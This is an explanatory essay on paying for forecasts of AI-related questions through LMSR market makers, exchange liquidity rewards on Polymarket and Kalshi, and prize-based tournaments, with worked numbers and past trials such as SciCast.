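Here qᵢ is the number of shares in outcome i that traders hold, and the sum runs over all outcomes. A trade that changes these holdings from q to q′ costs C(q′) − C(q). The current price of outcome i is

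pᵢ = exp(qᵢ/b) / Σ exp(qⱼ/b)

The prices always add up to $1. Buying shares in one outcome raises its price and lowers the others.

When nobody holds any shares, the price of Yes is 50 cents and C is $6,931. To raise the price to 60 cents, Anna has to buy 10,000 × ln(0.6/0.4), or about 4,055 Yes shares. This raises C to $9,163, so she pays $2,231, an average of 55 cents a share. If the answer is Yes, she collects $4,055, a gain of $1,823. If it is No, she loses the $2,231. Her gain and loss are the same as under the scoring rule.

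### The largest possible bill

The sponsor loses most if traders become certain of the correct answer. If the market starts with n equally likely outcomes, the maximum loss is b ln n. With b at $10,000, that is $6,931 for two outcomes and $23,026 for ten.

If the outcomes start with unequal probabilities, the sponsor's maximum loss is b ln(1/p), where p is the starting probability of the least likely outcome. With b set at $10,000, a question about an AI disaster that starts at 1% could therefore cost the sponsor $46,052. But if 1% is the right probability, the sponsor will probably lose much less, because its maximum loss is about $101 if the disaster doesn't happen. Its average loss would then be at most $560.

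Hanson showed that a sponsor who accepts the final forecast as correct should expect to lose b times the fall in entropy between the first forecast and the last. Entropy, −Σ p ln p, measures how uncertain a forecast is. The expected loss is lowest when the sponsor starts the market at its own estimate. Starting the disaster question at 50% would cap the loss at $6,931, but the sponsor would spend nearly all of that paying traders to show that a disaster is unlikely.

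### How much research $201 buys

If 60% is right, Anna wins $1,823 with probability 0.6 and loses $2,231 with probability 0.4, for an expected profit of about $201. In general, a trader who moves the forecast from p to the correct probability p′ expects to earn b times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them:

D = p′ ln(p′/p) + (1 − p′) ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p))

This quantity measures how far the old forecast was from the correct one. In Anna's case it is 0.0201. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Pari-Mutuel Information Market Design* (Agrawal, Delage and colleagues, 2009) describes it as the amount the sponsor is willing to spend to learn that its starting belief was wrong.

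The expected reward for a modest correction grows roughly with the square of its size. On average, moving the forecast from 50% to 55% earns about $50 if 55% is right, while moving it from 50% to 90% earns $3,681 if 90% is right. Someone who spends a week on research and concludes that the price was already correct earns nothing, even though that finding might have been useful to the sponsor.

A researcher doesn't know in advance where the evidence will lead. *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows that the expected profit from learning something is b times its mutual information with the outcome, which is the average amount by which it reduces uncertainty about that outcome. The post therefore calls b the price of one bit. With the natural logarithms used here, a bit costs 0.693b, or $6,931 when b is $10,000, which is the price of a complete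 answer to a question that starts at 50%.

If Anna's research is equally likely to leave her estimate at 60% or 40%, it is worth $201 to her. At $100 an hour, that pays for two hours of work, enough to read a model's safety documentation and check some past release dates, but not to run new tests on the model. The $20,000 analysis from the previous section would need a b of about $993,000, which exposes the sponsor to a possible loss of $688,000. Even then, Anna would have to stake about $222,000 and accept a 40% chance of losing it. A second analyst who did the same work would find the price already at 60% and earn nothing.

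### Choosing b

The table shows what happens in a two-outcome market that starts at 50%.

| b | Sponsor's maximum loss | Stake needed to reach 60% | Expected profit if 60% is right | Price after someone spends $500 on Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $69 | $22 | $2 | 99.7% |
| $10,000 | $6,931 | $2,231 | $201 | 52.4% |
| $1,000,000 | $693,147 | $223,144 | $20,136 | 50.02% |

If b is too small, traders can't earn enough to make research worthwhile, and one careless trader can move the price almost anywhere. Traders may not have enough money to correct the forecast if b is too large. For example, if ten experts all believed 60% and each put $500 into the last market in the table, they would raise the price only to 50.2%. Readers would mistake this price for the traders' forecast, though it would still be mostly the sponsor's opening guess.

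Brahma, Das and Magdon-Ismail (2010), in *Comparing Prediction Market Structures, With an Application to Market Making*, repeat an earlier description of setting b as a "black art". The value of b determines the maximum loss, how much a trade moves the price and how quickly the market adapts to news. If traders continue to disagree, the price keeps swinging around the middle of their opinions, and a small b makes the swings larger.

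The Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study funded by US intelligence, relied on its software supplier's experience to choose b. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) report in *Crowd Prediction Systems* that the project set b at 250 for every question, and each winning share paid $100 in play money. Buying 100 shares moved the price in a new market from $50 to $59.87. The market maker could lose up to about $17,300 in play money on a two-outcome question, compared with the $10,000 each trader started with.

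A sponsor could instead set b according to how much it expects traders to stake. Suppose twenty people are likely to stake $500 each, and the sponsor wants them to be able to move the forecast from 50% to 80% if they agree. Their combined $10,000 is just enough when b is about $10,900, which limits the sponsor's loss to about $7,600.

Choosing b is harder for unlikely disasters. With b at $10,000 and a starting forecast of 1%, a trader can double the forecast to 2% for $102, or raise it to 5% for $412. If 2% is right, a trader who knows this can expect to earn only $39 by correcting the forecast. Raising b to $100,000 multiplies both that profit and the cost of moving the price by ten. The sponsor would lose at most $5,600 on average if the 1% was right, but would need to be able to pay $460,517 in the worst case.

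### Which market makers have a limited loss

Chen and Pennock worked out which market makers can promise a maximum loss. They gave each one a utility function, which describes how much it values each level of wealth. The market maker quotes prices at which it doesn't mind making a tiny trade in either direction, so its expected utility stays constant as people trade. For any continuous utility function that always rises with wealth, the loss has a limit if and only if at least one of these conditions holds:

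- The function has no value below some level of wealth. Logarithmic utility is an example.
- Utility has an upper limit but no lower limit.

The LMSR meets the second condition. Its utility function is −exp(−m/b), where m is the program's gain, and this never rises above zero. In an even two-outcome market, the program starts with m = 0 and an expected utility of −1, and its pricing keeps expected utility at that level. The No half of the average can contribute at most zero, so the Yes half, −½ exp(−m/b), can't fall below −1. The program's gain if the outcome is Yes therefore can't fall below −b ln 2, which matches the maximum loss given earlier. A market maker with linear utility has no such limit on its loss, since it never changes its price and informed traders can keep buying.

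Chen and Pennock also proved that a sponsor can't get more liquidity at every price for the same maximum loss. If one symmetric design makes the price harder to move in some range than another does, it must make the price easier to move elsewhere. Moving the price near 50% takes more shares with the LMSR than with the market maker with logarithmic utility, but moving it near 0% or 100% takes fewer. A sponsor of questions about rare disasters might therefore prefer the market maker with logarithmic utility.

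If moving a two-outcome market by one cent must always take at least 100 shares, the sponsor has to risk at least $1,250, whichever market maker it uses. An LMSR needs a b of $2,500 to meet this requirement, which puts $1,733 at risk.

Dropping the loss limit can save money on average. Brahma and colleagues compared an LMSR with a program that learns from trades and has no loss limit. Students used play money to trade in both markets at once, betting on the results of random walks they watched on screen. The learning program made a profit in five of six experiments, while the LMSR lost money in all six. But in the remaining experiment the learning program lost 10,589 units, more than the LMSR could have lost, and in one of their simulations it lost over 50,000.

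### Deciding when and at what prices to lose

The maximum loss does not show when the sponsor pays, or at which prices. At any moment, the LMSR's remaining expected loss is at most b times the entropy of the current forecast. With b at $10,000, that limit is $6,931 when the forecast is 50%, $3,251 at 90% and $560 at 99%. How fast traders collect this money depends on how their beliefs change.

Moallemi, Robinson and Zhu (2026), in *Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets*, propose a design in which the sponsor loses the same fraction of the remaining money at every price. When news changes the right probability, the program's price is briefly out of date, and informed traders profit by correcting it. The design spreads these losses evenly. If V(p) is the value of the sponsor's pool at price p, and G(p) describes how strongly news moves the probability there, the pool has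 to satisfy

G(p)² V″(p) + βV(p) = 0

where V is zero at p = 0 and p = 1, and β is a constant that sets the rate of loss.

The right shape for the pool therefore depends on the question. In one of the paper's models, the outcome depends on whether a fluctuating score finishes above zero, like the lead in a football match. A race between two AI companies on a benchmark might look similar. The paper's formulas imply that, in this model, an LMSR loses its remaining value about 40% faster at a price of 1% than at 50%. The constant-product rule, a familiar design in decentralised finance, is more uneven, and its proportional rate of loss grows without limit as the price nears 0% or 100%. But in another model, where each piece of evidence shifts the log-odds by a similar amount, the constant-product rule loses value at the same proportional rate at every price.

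An even spread doesn't reduce the sponsor's expected loss, which still equals the pool's starting value if traders eventually learn the answer and correct the price. But it lets the sponsor control the timing of the loss by adding or withdrawing money on a schedule, without making some prices more expensive than others. In the football-style model, a pool that stays the same size incurs 32% of its expected loss in the last tenth of the market's life. Moallemi and colleagues work through two schedules in which the sponsor expects to lose a quarter of its money. Half of that expected loss occurs by the midpoint under one schedule, and two-thirds under the other.

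Losing the money early should suit sponsors of AI safety questions, since a warning about a dangerous capability is more useful a year ahead than a day ahead. But the theory assumes that news arrives smoothly and that the sponsor knows its pattern, and an unexpected model release can change traders' minds within an hour. The theory also assumes that some traders already know the correct probability. A sponsor can use it to calculate how much those traders will make, but not whether that would cover the cost of their research. Moallemi and colleagues leave fitting the models to real market data for future work.

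### DAGGRE and SciCast

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, paid for two long trials of Hanson's ideas at George Mason University. *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, a set of slides by Hanson, Twardy and colleagues (2013), describes the first, DAGGRE, which ran from September 2011 to May 2013. It covered foreign events, with about 100 questions open at a time and about 300 users a month. The project paid users $3,000 a month, none of which depended on how well they forecast.

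DAGGRE was one of five teams in an IARPA forecasting tournament. Berea, Maxwell and Twardy report in *Improving Forecasting Accuracy Using Bayesian Network Decomposition in Prediction Markets* that DAGGRE's market substantially beat a simple average of forecasts in the first year. But the US government's account, *ACE Forecasting*, states that after two years the Good Judgment Project had improved on the benchmark by more than the other four teams combined. Four of the five teams struggled to recruit and keep enough forecasters because regular forecasting took so much time.

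In 2013 the DAGGRE project moved from geopolitics to science and technology. *Sign up for DAGGRE to improve science & technology forecasting* (2013), from the AI safety research group MIRI, explains the move and encourages readers to join. The new market, SciCast, grew much larger. *SciCast* (Laskey, Hanson and colleagues, 2015) reports over 10,000 users, about 800 questions and about 200 forecasts a day, which averages one forecast per question every four days. IARPA's *Crowdsourcing Forecasts of Significant Science and Technology Events* reports that SciCast was up to 40% more accurate than its benchmarks, though this is the best case rather than the typical one.

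SciCast's users mainly played for points, so the market maker's losses were in points too. The project tested cash separately. *SciCast Pays Out Big*, a post on Hanson's blog, describes a four-week trial in 2014 with different rewards on different days:

- On Wednesdays, winners received a badge for their profile.
- On Fridays, they received a $25 gift card.
- On Tuesdays, they received both.

Each prize day had 60 winners, chosen at random from that day's valid forecasts and comments, so a hasty comment had the same chance of winning as a careful forecast. The site had been averaging fewer than 60 valid forecasts and comments a day, so almost anyone who took part could expect to win unless activity rose. The gift cards cost at most $12,000 in total. Laskey and colleagues report that small cash payments produced dramatic spikes in activity, while badges and thank-you notes did little.

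SciCast then began to pay for accuracy. Hanson thought its first attempt was weak because it measured accuracy only a few weeks after each trade. From November 2014 to March 2015, the 15 most accurate participants were to receive $2,250 each and the next 135 were to receive $225 each. *SciCast Pays Huge* gives the total as $86,000, although the listed prizes add up to $64,125. According to Wikipedia's *SciCast*, the site lost its main IARPA funding and had not reopened by January 2016.

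These trials don't show how much more research traders would do if b were larger. SciCast varied its gift cards, and the Good Judgment Project and Brahma and colleagues kept b fixed. The Good Judgment Project did find that accuracy depended on who was trading. In its final season it ran the same kind of LMSR market with two groups, one of 122 elite forecasters (mostly people who had finished in the top 2% of an earlier season) and one of 404 ordinary forecasters. Atanasov and colleagues report that the elite group's average Brier score was 20% better. The project also found an LMSR more accurate than an order book.

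### Forecasting combinations of events

DAGGRE and SciCast also let people bet on how events are related. Suppose a sponsor funds one question on whether a country will license AI developers and another on whether it will have a serious AI accident. With b set at $10,000, the sponsor could lose up to $13,863 in total on two separate markets. A single market on all four combinations of answers has the same maximum loss, and it also gives the probability of an accident if licensing happens. Hanson proved that combining any number of questions in this way leaves the maximum loss unchanged. He also showed that under the logarithmic rule, a bet on accidents given licensing does not change the probability of licensing.

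Prices for combinations of questions are hard to compute, because thirty yes-or-no questions have over a billion possible combinations of answers. The DAGGRE team's method, in *Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (2012), uses a Bayesian network, which stores the direct links between questions instead of every combination. Chen and colleagues warn that traders may exploit errors in approximate prices and cause a large or even infinite loss, so the limit on the sponsor's loss depends on computing prices accurately.

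### Where the sponsor's money can go

Much of a subsidy can go to people who did no research. Suppose Anna has moved the forecast on a model release from 50% to 60%, and the company then announces the release. Whoever reads the announcement first can buy until the price reaches 99% and earn $5,008, while Anna earns $1,823. The sponsor has spent 73% of this payout on news it would have heard anyway. It can avoid this by closing the market before a scheduled announcement. If it doesn't know the date, it can reduce b as important facts become public, as the LessWrong post also suggests.

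The scoring rule makes honest trading the best strategy only for traders who consider one trade at a time. Someone who plans to trade again could push the price in the wrong direction, wait for others to follow and then profit by correcting it. A well-informed trader might also wait if trading now would help competitors on a related question. The sponsor's maximum loss stays the same in both cases, but the forecast may be wrong for weeks.

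A small loss doesn't necessarily mean the market worked well. If nobody trades, the sponsor pays nothing and is left with its own opening guess. In the last experiment by Brahma and colleagues, the traders misunderstood which value the contract would pay. The price settled at around 60 when the correct value was 30, and the LMSR lost 92 units, its smallest loss in the six experiments.

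## Paying traders to post orders

Kalshi and Polymarket use order books, so a trader can buy only what someone else has offered to sell. A sponsor that wants an AI question traded on either exchange can post offers itself, as an automated market maker does, or pay other people to post them.

### Sponsors who trade for themselves

In 2023, Ezra Brodey, a former head of markets at a prediction market startup, and the programmer Nuño Sempere used a small grant to try the first method. They ran a bot that offered to trade on six Polymarket questions, including ones on the war in Ukraine, North Korean nuclear tests and the size of the AI model GPT-4.

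Brodey and Sempere put $6,040 into the six markets, and the bot took part in $76,292 of trading. When they reviewed the results, it had lost $4,391, two-thirds of it on whether Ukraine would cut Russia's land route to Crimea. It was $11 ahead on the GPT-4 market. The lost money went to people who traded against the bot, as they had intended. *Subsidize real-money prediction markets on high impact topics*, their later appeal for $90,000 on Manifund, a site where projects raise grants, describes the bot as "dumb money" for other traders to win.

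Paying for the trading didn't give them control over the questions. Brodey had hoped for a market on AI regulation, but Polymarket had come to prefer short questions that might go viral. It turned down some questions it had earlier agreed to list.

A sponsor that trades this way ends up holding contracts that the news has made worthless. Under a reward programme, other traders carry that risk. The sponsor spends a fixed sum each day, owns no contracts and can't lose more than it deposits. But it spends the money even if nobody learns anything, whereas the sponsor of an LMSR pays nothing if the forecast never moves.

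### How Polymarket scores an offer

Each rewarded market on Polymarket has a daily pool of money. According to Polymarket's *Liquidity Rewards*, an offer earns a share if it is big enough and close enough to the order book's midpoint, after an adjustment for very small orders. Its score is its size multiplied by

S = ((v − s) / v)²

where s is the offer's distance from the midpoint and v is the greatest distance that qualifies. (Live sports markets have an additional multiplier.)

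Suppose a contract on an AI benchmark has a midpoint of 50 cents and v is 3 cents. Anna offers to buy 1,000 contracts at 49 cents and to sell 1,000 at 51, which earns her 444 points on each side. Ben does the same at 48 and 52 cents and earns 111. If nobody else posts offers, Anna gets 80% of the pool, so a pool of $30 a day would pay her $24 and Ben $6, whether or not anyone traded with them.

A trader's score is normally that of their weaker side, so traders earn more by offering both to buy and to sell. A trader who posts on only one side gets a third of the points, or none if the midpoint is below 10 cents or above 90 cents. Contracts on unlikely AI disasters fall in these ranges.

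Polymarket checks the order book once a minute at a random moment, and each check counts equally. If Anna takes her orders down for an hour, Ben gets all the credit for that hour.

### Who adds to the pool

Polymarket pays for some rewards itself, and by February 2026 it had also opened its reward pools to outside sponsors. In an example from TradeInformer's *What are Sponsor Rewards on Polymarket and how do they work*, a sponsor deposits $1,000 and sets a rate of $100 a day, so the money lasts ten days. The sponsor earns nothing back and, as van Haaster points out in *Polymarket Opens the Pipes*, can't withdraw the money even if the question interests nobody. Polymarket adds the sponsor's daily rate to its own, so traders compete for a single pool.

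Most of the visible money goes to subjects that attract gamblers. For one August, Polymarket set aside $1 million for cryptocurrency contracts lasting five minutes to four hours, including $300,000 for five-minute bets on Bitcoin. Outside sponsors also fund these subjects. An April 2026 snapshot in Struct's *Markets with Rewards* lists a tennis match in Monte Carlo with three sponsors and $2,404.50 in daily rewards.

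### Kalshi's stricter test

Kalshi's *Liquidity Incentive Program*, which runs until 1 January 2027, pays traders only while the order book is deep enough on both sides. Kalshi sets a target size for each market, between 100 and 20,000 contracts. To find a reference price, it starts at the best bid and adds up contracts at each lower price until the total reaches a fifth of the target, so a tiny order can't set the reference price. Orders at that price or better get full credit, and each price step further away multiplies the credit by a discount factor. With a factor of 0.5, an order for 1,000 contracts two steps away counts as 250.

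If either side falls short of the target when Kalshi takes its snapshot, nobody earns anything for that second, so the total payout shrinks. In Kalshi's example, a market has a $100 reward and meets the target in 8,000 of 10,000 snapshots. A trader with 20% of the score receives $16 instead of $20.

| | Polymarket | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| How often it checks the book | Once a minute | Once a second |
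| If the book is empty part of the time | Those who did post share the full pool | The pool shrinks in proportion |
| Smallest payment | $1 | $1 |
| Who funds the pool | Polymarket and any sponsor | Kalshi, at $1 to $1,000 per market per day |
| Who can't earn rewards | – | Kalshi's staff and affiliates, users outside the US, brokers and their customers |

Kalshi also hires professionals through its *Liquidity Provider Program*, in which firms that have signed a market maker agreement bid in an "auction" by stating the lowest payment they would accept to meet a set of requirements. A sponsor could use such bids to learn what it costs to keep offers open on a question about AI rather than on a football match.

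### Ten AI markets at $30 a day

In 2025 an active Polymarket trader asked funders for $55,000 to pay rewards on ten AI markets for six months, at $30 a day for each market. Polymarket had about 25 AI markets. The trader considered most of them uninteresting and all of them thin, and blamed low rewards. Polymarket was spending about $17,000 a day on rewards across the site, but only $5 a day on the market for whether AI would win a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

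Like Whitaker and Mazlish, the trader thought that skilled traders ignore small markets, and expected that deeper markets would make checking an odd price worth their time. The trader guessed from experience that $30 a day would increase liquidity significantly and that further increases would achieve less. The trader suggested starting at $100 a day for a few days to attract attention. The plan looked cheap to test, since a funder who pays by the day can stop at any time.

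Rewards often fail to produce trading when prices jump around, because the people posting orders lose too much. The trader expected this to be less of a problem in markets on AI, where the chance of an event a year away doesn't usually change much from day to day.

The trader disclosed that they stood to gain from the plan, because it would bring outside money to a site where they traded. They offered to stay out of the sponsored markets or to contribute some of their own money.

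It is unclear whether anyone provided the $55,000. A Polymarket employee had shown interest, but the company had no formal process for accepting outside money. It now has one, so a funder could run the same trial on any AI question Polymarket lists.

### Fradkin and Karger's $10 million plan

The economists Andrey Fradkin (Boston University) and Ezra Karger (Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and Forecasting Research Institute) have proposed a far larger scheme. In their 2026 Empiricrafting essay, *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, they ask AI labs, big technology companies and philanthropists to fund markets on how AI will change the economy. Students choosing a career and officials designing retraining programmes need to know which occupations will shrink, and when. Expert surveys aren't that detailed, and the experts lose nothing if they are wrong.

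Fradkin and Karger want contracts on employment and wages in particular occupations one, two and five years ahead, along with contracts on AI benchmarks. If traders expected AI to improve quickly but employment to change slowly, comparing the two kinds of contract could show how long they thought employers would take to adopt it.

They list four requirements for a contract:

- **Verifiability.** Anyone can check the answer. "Employment in this occupation will be below this number" passes, but "AI will have caused the fall" does not, because nobody can observe the cause.
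- **Stability.** Someone will keep publishing the figure and measuring it in the same way. US labour statistics, which cover about 830 occupations, pass. Figures that a single company releases voluntarily do not.
- **Robustness to gaming.** The quantity is too large for a trader to shift. A rich trader might distort the sales of one product, but not national employment in a major occupation.
- **Attention.** Enough people care about the answer to trade on it.

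Many questions about AI safety would fail the second test, because companies decide how much to disclose about accidents and internal evaluations. Money can help only with the fourth test. Fradkin and Karger say that unemployment contracts have failed to attract interest so far, though they think the causes are fixable. They would rather have sponsors fund rewards than trade on their own account, but they don't know how much sponsorship a market needs for its price to be informative.

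On Manifund, they asked for $250,000 for the first stage, which would be four months of interviewing exchanges and market makers, designing contracts, working through the legal questions and estimating the subsidy. None of this money would go to traders. The full programme would cost about $10 million. That is enough to pay $30 a day on about 180 markets for five years, so they presumably plan either a very large set of contracts or much higher rewards.

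Their request lists four ways the project could fail: they might not raise enough for the subsidies, regulators might outlaw the contracts, too few people might trade even with incentives, or traders might be unable to build models that forecast the economy better than existing methods. In the last case, larger rewards wouldn't help, because traders would have nothing to discover at a reasonable cost.

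In August 2026 the request was still open for pledges, and Fradkin and Karger reported that they had raised nothing. They appear to have received no grant since. Metaculus already runs a cash-prize tournament on similar labour questions.

### What $70,000 bought in one market

Rewards bring in offers. On 17 February 2026, someone added about $70,000 in rewards to Polymarket's market on whether Jesus Christ would return before 2027. *How Sponsored Liquidity Rewards Rewired Polymarket's Jesus Market*, by Telonex, a company that sells prediction market data, compares the week before with the three days after.

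The number of traders posting offers rose from 302 to 639, and the five largest handled a smaller share of the volume. The quantity available at the best prices rose 23.5-fold. Previously, the order book could have absorbed a $100,000 purchase of Yes only 4.3% of the time, but afterwards it always could. The spread didn't change because it was already as narrow as Polymarket allows.

Pushing the price up by a cent became 7.8 times as expensive, which made the market harder to manipulate. A sponsor of a question on AI catastrophe would value that, because a cheap trade could otherwise produce an alarming headline.

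But the extra depth can't have reflected better information because, as Telonex notes, no new data arrive about the second coming. People who joined the day after the sponsorship had a typical profit of $7.52, against $30.10 for earlier traders, though they had had less time to make one.

### Where the researcher's pay comes from

A reward goes to the trader who posts an offer. A researcher who buys at the posted price receives none of it directly and still has to profit at that trader's expense. The trader will keep posting offers only if the rewards cover the losses.

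Over time, traders who post orders can't lose more to informed traders than they receive in rewards and win from everyone else. This sets a rough limit on how much research the subsidy can support.

The post *When should prediction markets be subsidized* points out that serious policy markets have few gamblers to cover such losses. In a market like that, the 2025 proposal's $5,500 per market is about the most that all researchers together could expect to win. At $100 an hour, that would pay for 55 hours of work, or fewer after the traders who post orders take their share.

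The same $5,500 could fund an LMSR with b at about $7,900. A researcher who correctly moved its forecast from 50% to 60% would expect to earn about $160, and the sponsor would keep whatever part of the $5,500 wasn't lost to traders. But rewards on a large exchange put the question in front of people who already trade there, and if gamblers join, their losses add to what the researchers earn.

Sudden news makes posting offers expensive. Suppose Anna earns $15 a day for keeping 1,000 contracts on offer at 51 cents, and an AI company then announces a result that makes Yes worth 90 cents. The first trader to read the announcement buys all 1,000, and Anna loses $390, or 26 days of rewards. One such day a month would wipe out most of her income, even though most days in an AI market are quiet, as the 2025 proposal noted. She can protect herself by withdrawing her offers whenever an announcement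 seems likely, but this leaves few offers in the market just when people want to consult it.

Polymarket's formula bases rewards on how close orders are to the midpoint, which the traders' own orders determine. In a quiet market where nobody with better information arrives, traders collecting rewards do best by placing their orders close to one another's, and the displayed probability may be little more than their shared guess.

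### Order books compared with automated market makers

Zang, Andrade and Nakajima (2026), in *Who Aggregates Information*, model what happens when the same question trades on an order book and through an LMSR. In their model, people post offers before the news arrives. If the news could move the price past an offer, an informed trader takes it and the poster loses. Posters therefore keep their offers outside the range of prices the news could produce, and profit from people who overpay. Informed traders go to the LMSR, which always quotes a price, so most of the information enters there.

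Reward programmes push traders the other way, towards the midpoint. Polymarket, for example, pays only for offers within a few cents of it. The model doesn't include such rewards, but if it is right about the danger, a sponsor has to pay traders enough to post offers there that they would otherwise refuse to make.

The paper's trading data support part of the theory. In about 24 hours of five-minute Bitcoin contracts on Polymarket, covering 738,393 trades, regular posters made $45,300 while ordinary traders lost $66,700. The posters earned 91.4% of their profit by holding contracts until they paid out, and the rest by buying and selling before then. But these data include no automated market maker, so they can't show whether informed traders would move to one. Five-minute bets on Bitcoin are also very different from a two-year question about AI.

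A second set of data covers events with several possible outcomes, such as which company will have the best AI model. Buying Yes on every outcome guarantees a payment of $1, so any cost above $1 is a markup. Across 16,036 Polymarket events, Zang and colleagues found that the markup grew with the number of outcomes. Their estimate implies that a full set costs about 10 cents more with ten outcomes than with two. The pattern disappeared when they included only events where the latest trade in every outcome was at least 100 shares, which suggests that it comes from small orders in thin order books. An LMSR avoids the problem because its prices always add up to $1.

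### Whether the forecasts improve

None of this measures whether rewards make forecasts more accurate. *What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets* (Dalen, 2026) sets out how to test this, but its results come from 320 simulated markets whose behaviour Dalen designed in advance. The simulation checks that the method works but provides no evidence about real traders.

Dalen's hypotheses are still useful to a sponsor. One is that rewards may reduce trading costs more than they improve forecasts. Another is that fast traders may take most of the benefit, because a narrow spread before an important announcement doesn't help someone who arrives a minute after it. The evidence from real markets is the link Schwarz found between volume and accuracy in long-running markets, but public attention could explain that link.

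A funder could settle much of this by writing, say, 100 similar AI questions, offering rewards on a randomly chosen half, and comparing the Brier scores of the two halves. Fradkin and Karger have said they want to experiment with the size of sponsorship, and they would learn more from random assignment than from another case like the Jesus market.

Such a test might miss a problem raised by one trader who commented on their essay: a few big sponsors with similar views can produce a market with a narrow spread and real volume that adds no new information. This applies most clearly to sponsors who post their own offers, since a reward pool doesn't push the price in either direction. But sponsors of reward pools still choose the questions, and a group of AI companies might prefer to pay for forecasts of productivity rather than accidents.

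### Collecting rewards without helping

Some traders will look for ways to earn rewards without taking useful risks. Programmes that pay for trading volume are the easiest to exploit, because people can trade with themselves or with a partner (wash trading). Kalshi pays for both volume and offers. Random snapshots make it harder to post an offer just before each check and remove it afterwards, but traders can still collect rewards through months when nothing happens.

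In August 2026, staff at the CFTC, a US regulator, published advice on these schemes for licensed exchanges. *CFTC Advisory on Incentive Programs for Prediction Markets* (Larsen, Molesworth and colleagues, 2026) summarises the advice, which is that exchanges should watch for wash trading, avoid rewards that guarantee a profit or cover traders' losses, and manage the conflict of interest when a market maker belongs to the exchange. Exchanges had until 14 September to file amendments to existing programmes.

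Under the staff's advice, rewards must be open to traders on equal, published terms, so a licensed exchange would find it hard to reserve them for AI researchers. A promise to reimburse anyone who loses money to better-informed traders might be the simplest way to attract offers on a risky AI question, but it is the kind of guarantee the staff warned against.

### Insiders at AI companies

Sponsored AI markets are attractive to people who already know how they will resolve. Van Haaster gives the example of a trader who wants to place a $50,000 bet in a thin market and spends $100 on five days of rewards to attract enough offers. Suppose that trader works at an AI company and knows it will release a model this month. If they could spend the $50,000 on Yes shares at an average of 30 cents each, they would gain about $117,000 when the contract paid out. The people who had posted offers to earn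 a share of the $100 would lose that amount.

Insider trading would make the price more accurate, and a sponsor who only wants information might not mind it. But traders who expect to lose to insiders will ask for larger rewards for posting orders, or leave. Employees of AI companies can also influence some of the outcomes they bet on, for instance by delaying a release or choosing which benchmark results to publish.

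The law offers some protection. *Trading On Tomorrow* (2026), a paper by the law firm Katten, reports that the CFTC intends to pursue insider trading in prediction markets aggressively. It adds that in April 2026 the agency charged a US service member with insider trading in contracts related to the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

Fradkin and Karger are considering whether to bar employees of leading AI companies from their markets. A ban would reassure the people posting offers, but it would exclude many of the people who know the most about dangerous capabilities.

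Gómez-Cram and colleagues credit accurate prices to an informed minority of about 3% of Polymarket accounts, which took more than 30% of the gains. *How AI will save prediction markets* cites this finding and asks why a sponsor should subsidise a market when it could pay those traders directly.

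## Prizes and fees in tournaments and expert panels

A sponsor can also pay forecasters directly instead of through a market. It can offer prizes for the best forecasts, which reward finishing ahead of other people, or pay a fee to everyone who completes the survey. It can also hire people who have forecast well before, which rewards their past record.

### How a single prize distorts forecasts

A prize for the best score can reward forecasters for exaggerating. Suppose twenty people enter a one-question contest with a $10,000 prize, and all of them believe that an AI company has a 70% chance of releasing its next model by June. If they all report 70%, they tie and get $500 each. If one of them reports 100% instead, that person wins alone whenever the company meets the deadline, which is 70% of the time, and so has expected winnings of $7,000. The scoring rule is still proper, since the exaggerated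 forecast has a worse expected score, but the prize depends only on who comes first.

The other nineteen can work this out too. If everybody moves to 100%, someone can gain by reporting 0% and winning alone in the remaining 30% of cases. Once 14 people report 100% and six report 0%, nobody can gain by switching, because each of them again expects $500. The average of these twenty reports is still 70%. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, cite a theoretical result that averaging strategic forecasts can beat averaging honest ones. But the average in my example comes out at exactly 70% only because the contestants know one another's beliefs. The median of the twenty reports is 100%, and the community forecast that Metaculus publishes is a kind of median.

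Some contestants do play this way. Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, runs one every year on the US college basketball tournament. Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, modelled both the games and what his competitors were likely to submit, then picked the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. Witkowski and colleagues point out that this hurts the sponsor, because the forecasts are less honest and contestants spend time studying each other instead of the question.

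Sponsors still like big prizes because they attract attention and are easy to administer. Netflix's $1 million prize for the best predictions of how its users would rate films got more news coverage than thousands of small payments would have.

### More questions help, up to a point

One remedy is to ask more questions, so that luck matters less. If the twenty contestants faced a hundred independent questions like the one above, someone who reported 100% every time would have less than a 0.1% chance of winning. But someone who exaggerated on just one question would still win alone 70% of the time, because the other nineteen would tie. This does much less harm, since that person's other 99 forecasts are honest.

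Very good forecasters can have the opposite temptation, to report less confidence than they have. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, considered a contestant who knows the right probabilities while the rest know nothing and report 50%. If each event has a 90% chance of going the way she expects, an honest report of 90% beats 50% on the Brier score when more than 70% of the events do so. If she reports 70% instead, her expected accuracy is lower, but she wins when more than 60% of them do.

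In a ten-question contest against one such rival, this hedge raises her chance of winning from 96% to 99%. Monroe and colleagues proved that the incentive survives however many questions the organiser adds, contrary to what many in the field had assumed. With 32 questions, though, the gain is less than a tenth of a percentage point, so few people would bother to look for it. The researchers also found that two contestants report almost honestly if they are unsure enough about each other's forecasts and about the outcomes.

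### Paying by score

A sponsor can remove the distortion by paying each forecaster in proportion to a proper score, such as $500 times one minus the Brier penalty. A forecaster who thinks an event is 70% likely then expects $395 for reporting 70% and $350 for reporting 100%, whatever other forecasters do.

This is an expensive way to buy information. A person who does no research and reports 50% is sure of $375. Twenty honest forecasters would cost the sponsor $7,900 in total on average, and only $400 of that would reward them for knowing more than someone who reports 50%. The sponsor could pay only for improvement over a 50% forecast, but it would then have to collect money from everyone who did worse. An LMSR can do this because its traders, unlike volunteers answering a survey, put up their stakes in advance.

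Metaculus bases tournament prizes on its Peer score, which measures how far a forecaster's logarithmic score is above or below the average of everyone else's. It adds up each person's Peer scores over a tournament, squares the total, and divides the prize pool in proportion to the squares. People with negative totals get nothing.

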